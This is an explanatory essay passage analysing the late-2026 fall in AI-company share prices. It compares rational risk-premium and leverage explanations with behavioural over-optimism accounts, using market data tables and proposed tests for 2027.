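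Short-term rates mattered more to companies that needed to borrow. On 4 December traders saw a 95 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter of a point the following week. They expected two more increases in 2027, down from three before a report that morning showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November.

### Profits rose but the outlook for growth weakened

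Current profits were still strong. Nvidia reported "bumper profits" in the week ending 20 November, according to *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* (Rennison, 2026). The advertising technology company AppLovin gained 31 per cent on 5 November, one of the worst days of the year, after beating analysts' forecasts, so good results could still lift a technology share.

News about later years was worse. Recent company reports pointed to supply shortages that could slow growth. Ives now expected spending growth to peak earlier than he had previously forecast, though he still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. His downgrade was prominent, but it does not show that the average forecast fell.

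OpenAI's revenue was the clearest disappointment. At the end of November it was about $50 billion on an annualised basis, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's fourth-quarter target, implying a target of about $62 billion. Two flat months do not establish a trend, but AI companies' share prices depended on rapid growth. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 per cent to a loss of 7 per cent in one day's trading in Tokyo.

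The 2009 model predicts that profits rise while share prices fall, as happened here, but it does not predict a fall on news of limits on data centres. In the model, such limits would delay adoption, which should lower the risk premium and support AI share prices. Prices most likely fell because investors expected less growth.

The convexity argument fits better. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit. If so, they had become less confident of the most profitable outcomes, on which much of a share's option value depends. In the earlier example, a share whose dividends would grow by either 1 or 9 per cent a year fell in price by 16 per cent when the chance of fast growth dropped from 50 to 40 per cent. A modest change of opinion may therefore have been enough to cause the Nasdaq's fall.

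Over-optimism would produce the same pattern. Analysts' long-term forecasts reached a record in the spring, and investors who believed them would also have cut their growth estimates in the autumn.

### Other shares did not follow AI shares down

If AI's risk had been spreading to the whole economy, other shares should have fallen too. The table shows how they moved on six of the roughly 40 trading days after the record. The figures for 2 December come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

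| Day | Nasdaq | Dow | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −5.5% | −3.4% | Fell across the market |
| 13 November | −0.9% | +0.1% | 6 of 11 sectors rose |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −1.9% | Most shares outside technology rose |
| 30 November | +1.5% | +0.1% | 6 of 11 sectors fell |
| 2 December | −0.4% | +0.6% | 7 of 11 sectors rose |
| 4 December | −2.4% | −0.8% | More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell |

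5 November is the only day that looks like a case of AI's risk spreading to the whole market, and even then the Dow mostly gave back the previous day's gain. On the other days, investors seem to have moved money between AI shares and other shares. If AI companies made up half of the S&P 500 on 20 November and the other half did not move, shares in AI companies fell by about 7.4 per cent on average.

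By 4 December the Dow was only 1.5 per cent below its level of 6 October. The beta of AI shares against other shares had probably not risen much, though two months of daily prices are too few to estimate it reliably.

American consumers also seemed largely unaffected. The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index rose sharply in November, although people with the largest shareholdings said their finances had worsened.

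Volatility rose as prices fell. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, jumped more than 65 per cent to 27.45 on 5 November. On 20 November it passed 30 for the first time since March, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. This fits the 2009 model, which predicts that volatility peaks when prices reach their lowest point, but it is weak evidence for the model because the VIX usually jumps in any sharp fall.

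Trading volume could have been more informative, since it should fall when disagreement fades and surge briefly when extrapolators sell. Reuters described trading as thin during the rebound on 27 November, but that was the day after Thanksgiving, when the market was open for only half a day. A useful test would need to compare several months of turnover in AI shares with turnover in other shares.

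### Indebted builders fell furthest

By 5 November, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record high. The Nasdaq had lost 12 per cent. That day, CoreWeave fell 9.8 per cent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses, each fell between 2 and 4 per cent.

Debt alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose two companies each own data centres worth $100 million, and one owes $60 million. If the data centres lose 20 per cent of their value, the shares of the company without debt also lose 20 per cent. The indebted company's shares fall by half, from $40 million to $20 million. The arithmetic is the same whether the data centres lost value because of lower expected rents, a higher risk premium or fading enthusiasm.

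Lenders were also becoming more cautious. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record on 5 November. Later that month SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3 per cent to sell $32 billion of debt, which amounts to about $2.7 billion of interest a year. For companies like these, discount-rate news becomes cash-flow news, because when lenders demand a higher return, the company pays more interest and has less left for its shareholders.

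Limits on new data centres may even help some cash-rich companies. If computing power becomes scarcer, owners of existing data centres can charge more for it and may spend less on new ones. This may be one reason the largest cloud companies held up on 4 November while other technology shares fell. Investors also continued to distinguish between cloud companies. Alphabet gained 7.4 per cent on 30 November after analysts praised its new AI model, whereas Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years on 4 December. If investors had lost enthusiasm in general, the two companies' shares would have moved more alike.

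### Why elections and interest rates fit neither explanation

An election can lower the price of a share whether or not investors had valued it correctly. Suppose a share is worth $100 if governments leave data centres alone and $80 if they limit them. Rational investors who see a 40 per cent chance of limits will pay $92, assuming they demand no premium for bearing the risk. If governments then impose limits, the price falls by 13 per cent. Overconfident investors who had ignored the risk would have paid $100 and lost 20 per cent.

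The two cases differ in what investors believed before the vote, which the fall does not show. Opinion polls and betting odds from October would be better evidence. If they pointed to a Democratic victory and tighter limits, and AI shares had barely reacted, investors had probably paid too little attention to politics.

The Federal Reserve's rate increases are also a separate cause. They followed from inflation and high energy prices, and they lower the value of most shares. The 2009 model assumes a constant riskless rate, and prices in the behavioural models fall without central bank action.

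Outside shocks can still start a fall that the models describe. An election could be the public event that ends a boom in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. It could also make rational investors notice how much of their wealth depends on AI.

### Why eight weeks of prices cannot settle the question

The rebound suggests that part of the fall on 20 November was temporary. The Nasdaq regained 44 per cent of its total loss by 1 December, although the outlook for data centres had not obviously improved. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, noted that "fast money" investors had cut their borrowing and their technology holdings and might have to buy back in. Prices can fall too far when such investors have to sell, but that does not show that the earlier prices were too high.

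A strategist at BNP Paribas described the day's selling as panic, and the head of trading at E*Trade called it "highly sentiment driven" because the economy and company fundamentals were solid. Neither had a direct measure of sentiment. They inferred it from a fall they could not otherwise explain, but a higher risk premium could also have caused the fall.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the price falls in the models, which last 2.7 years on average in the six-year simulations of the 2009 model and about five quarters in the extrapolation model. Of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, only five became bear markets, meaning falls of at least 20 per cent. The autumn 2026 sell-off may have been the start of a long fall or a brief interruption of the boom.

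### Figures that would favour each side in 2027

| Figure | Would favour the rational explanation | Would favour the behavioural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' 2027 earnings compared with forecasts from autumn 2026 | Misses are unrelated to how much analysts had raised their forecasts | Misses are largest where analysts had raised their forecasts most |
| Beta of AI shares against shares outside AI | Rises strongly while profit forecasts also rise | Stays low while AI shares fall |
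| Anthropic's share price as insiders become free to sell, from 15 December to 2 February | Changes little on average | Falls without bad news about profits, and trading dries up |
| Returns that fund managers expect | Low after prices rise, high after they fall | High after prices rise, low after they fall |

The beta test applies only to the 2009 mechanism. If uncertainty about growth is resolving instead, beta could stay low even though investors are rational. The Anthropic test covers one company and four releases, so an unrelated piece of news could easily spoil it.

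Revenue and spending would show how well AI is doing. Ives's forecast of more than $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027 is one benchmark, and OpenAI's revenue is another. OpenAI may list its shares next year, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). It would then have to publish its accounts. If spending and revenue both exceed expectations but AI shares keep falling along with the rest of the market, the most likely cause would be a higher risk premium. If both fall short, investors could have been either over-optimistic or unlucky, and comparing forecast errors across companies would be the best way to tell which.
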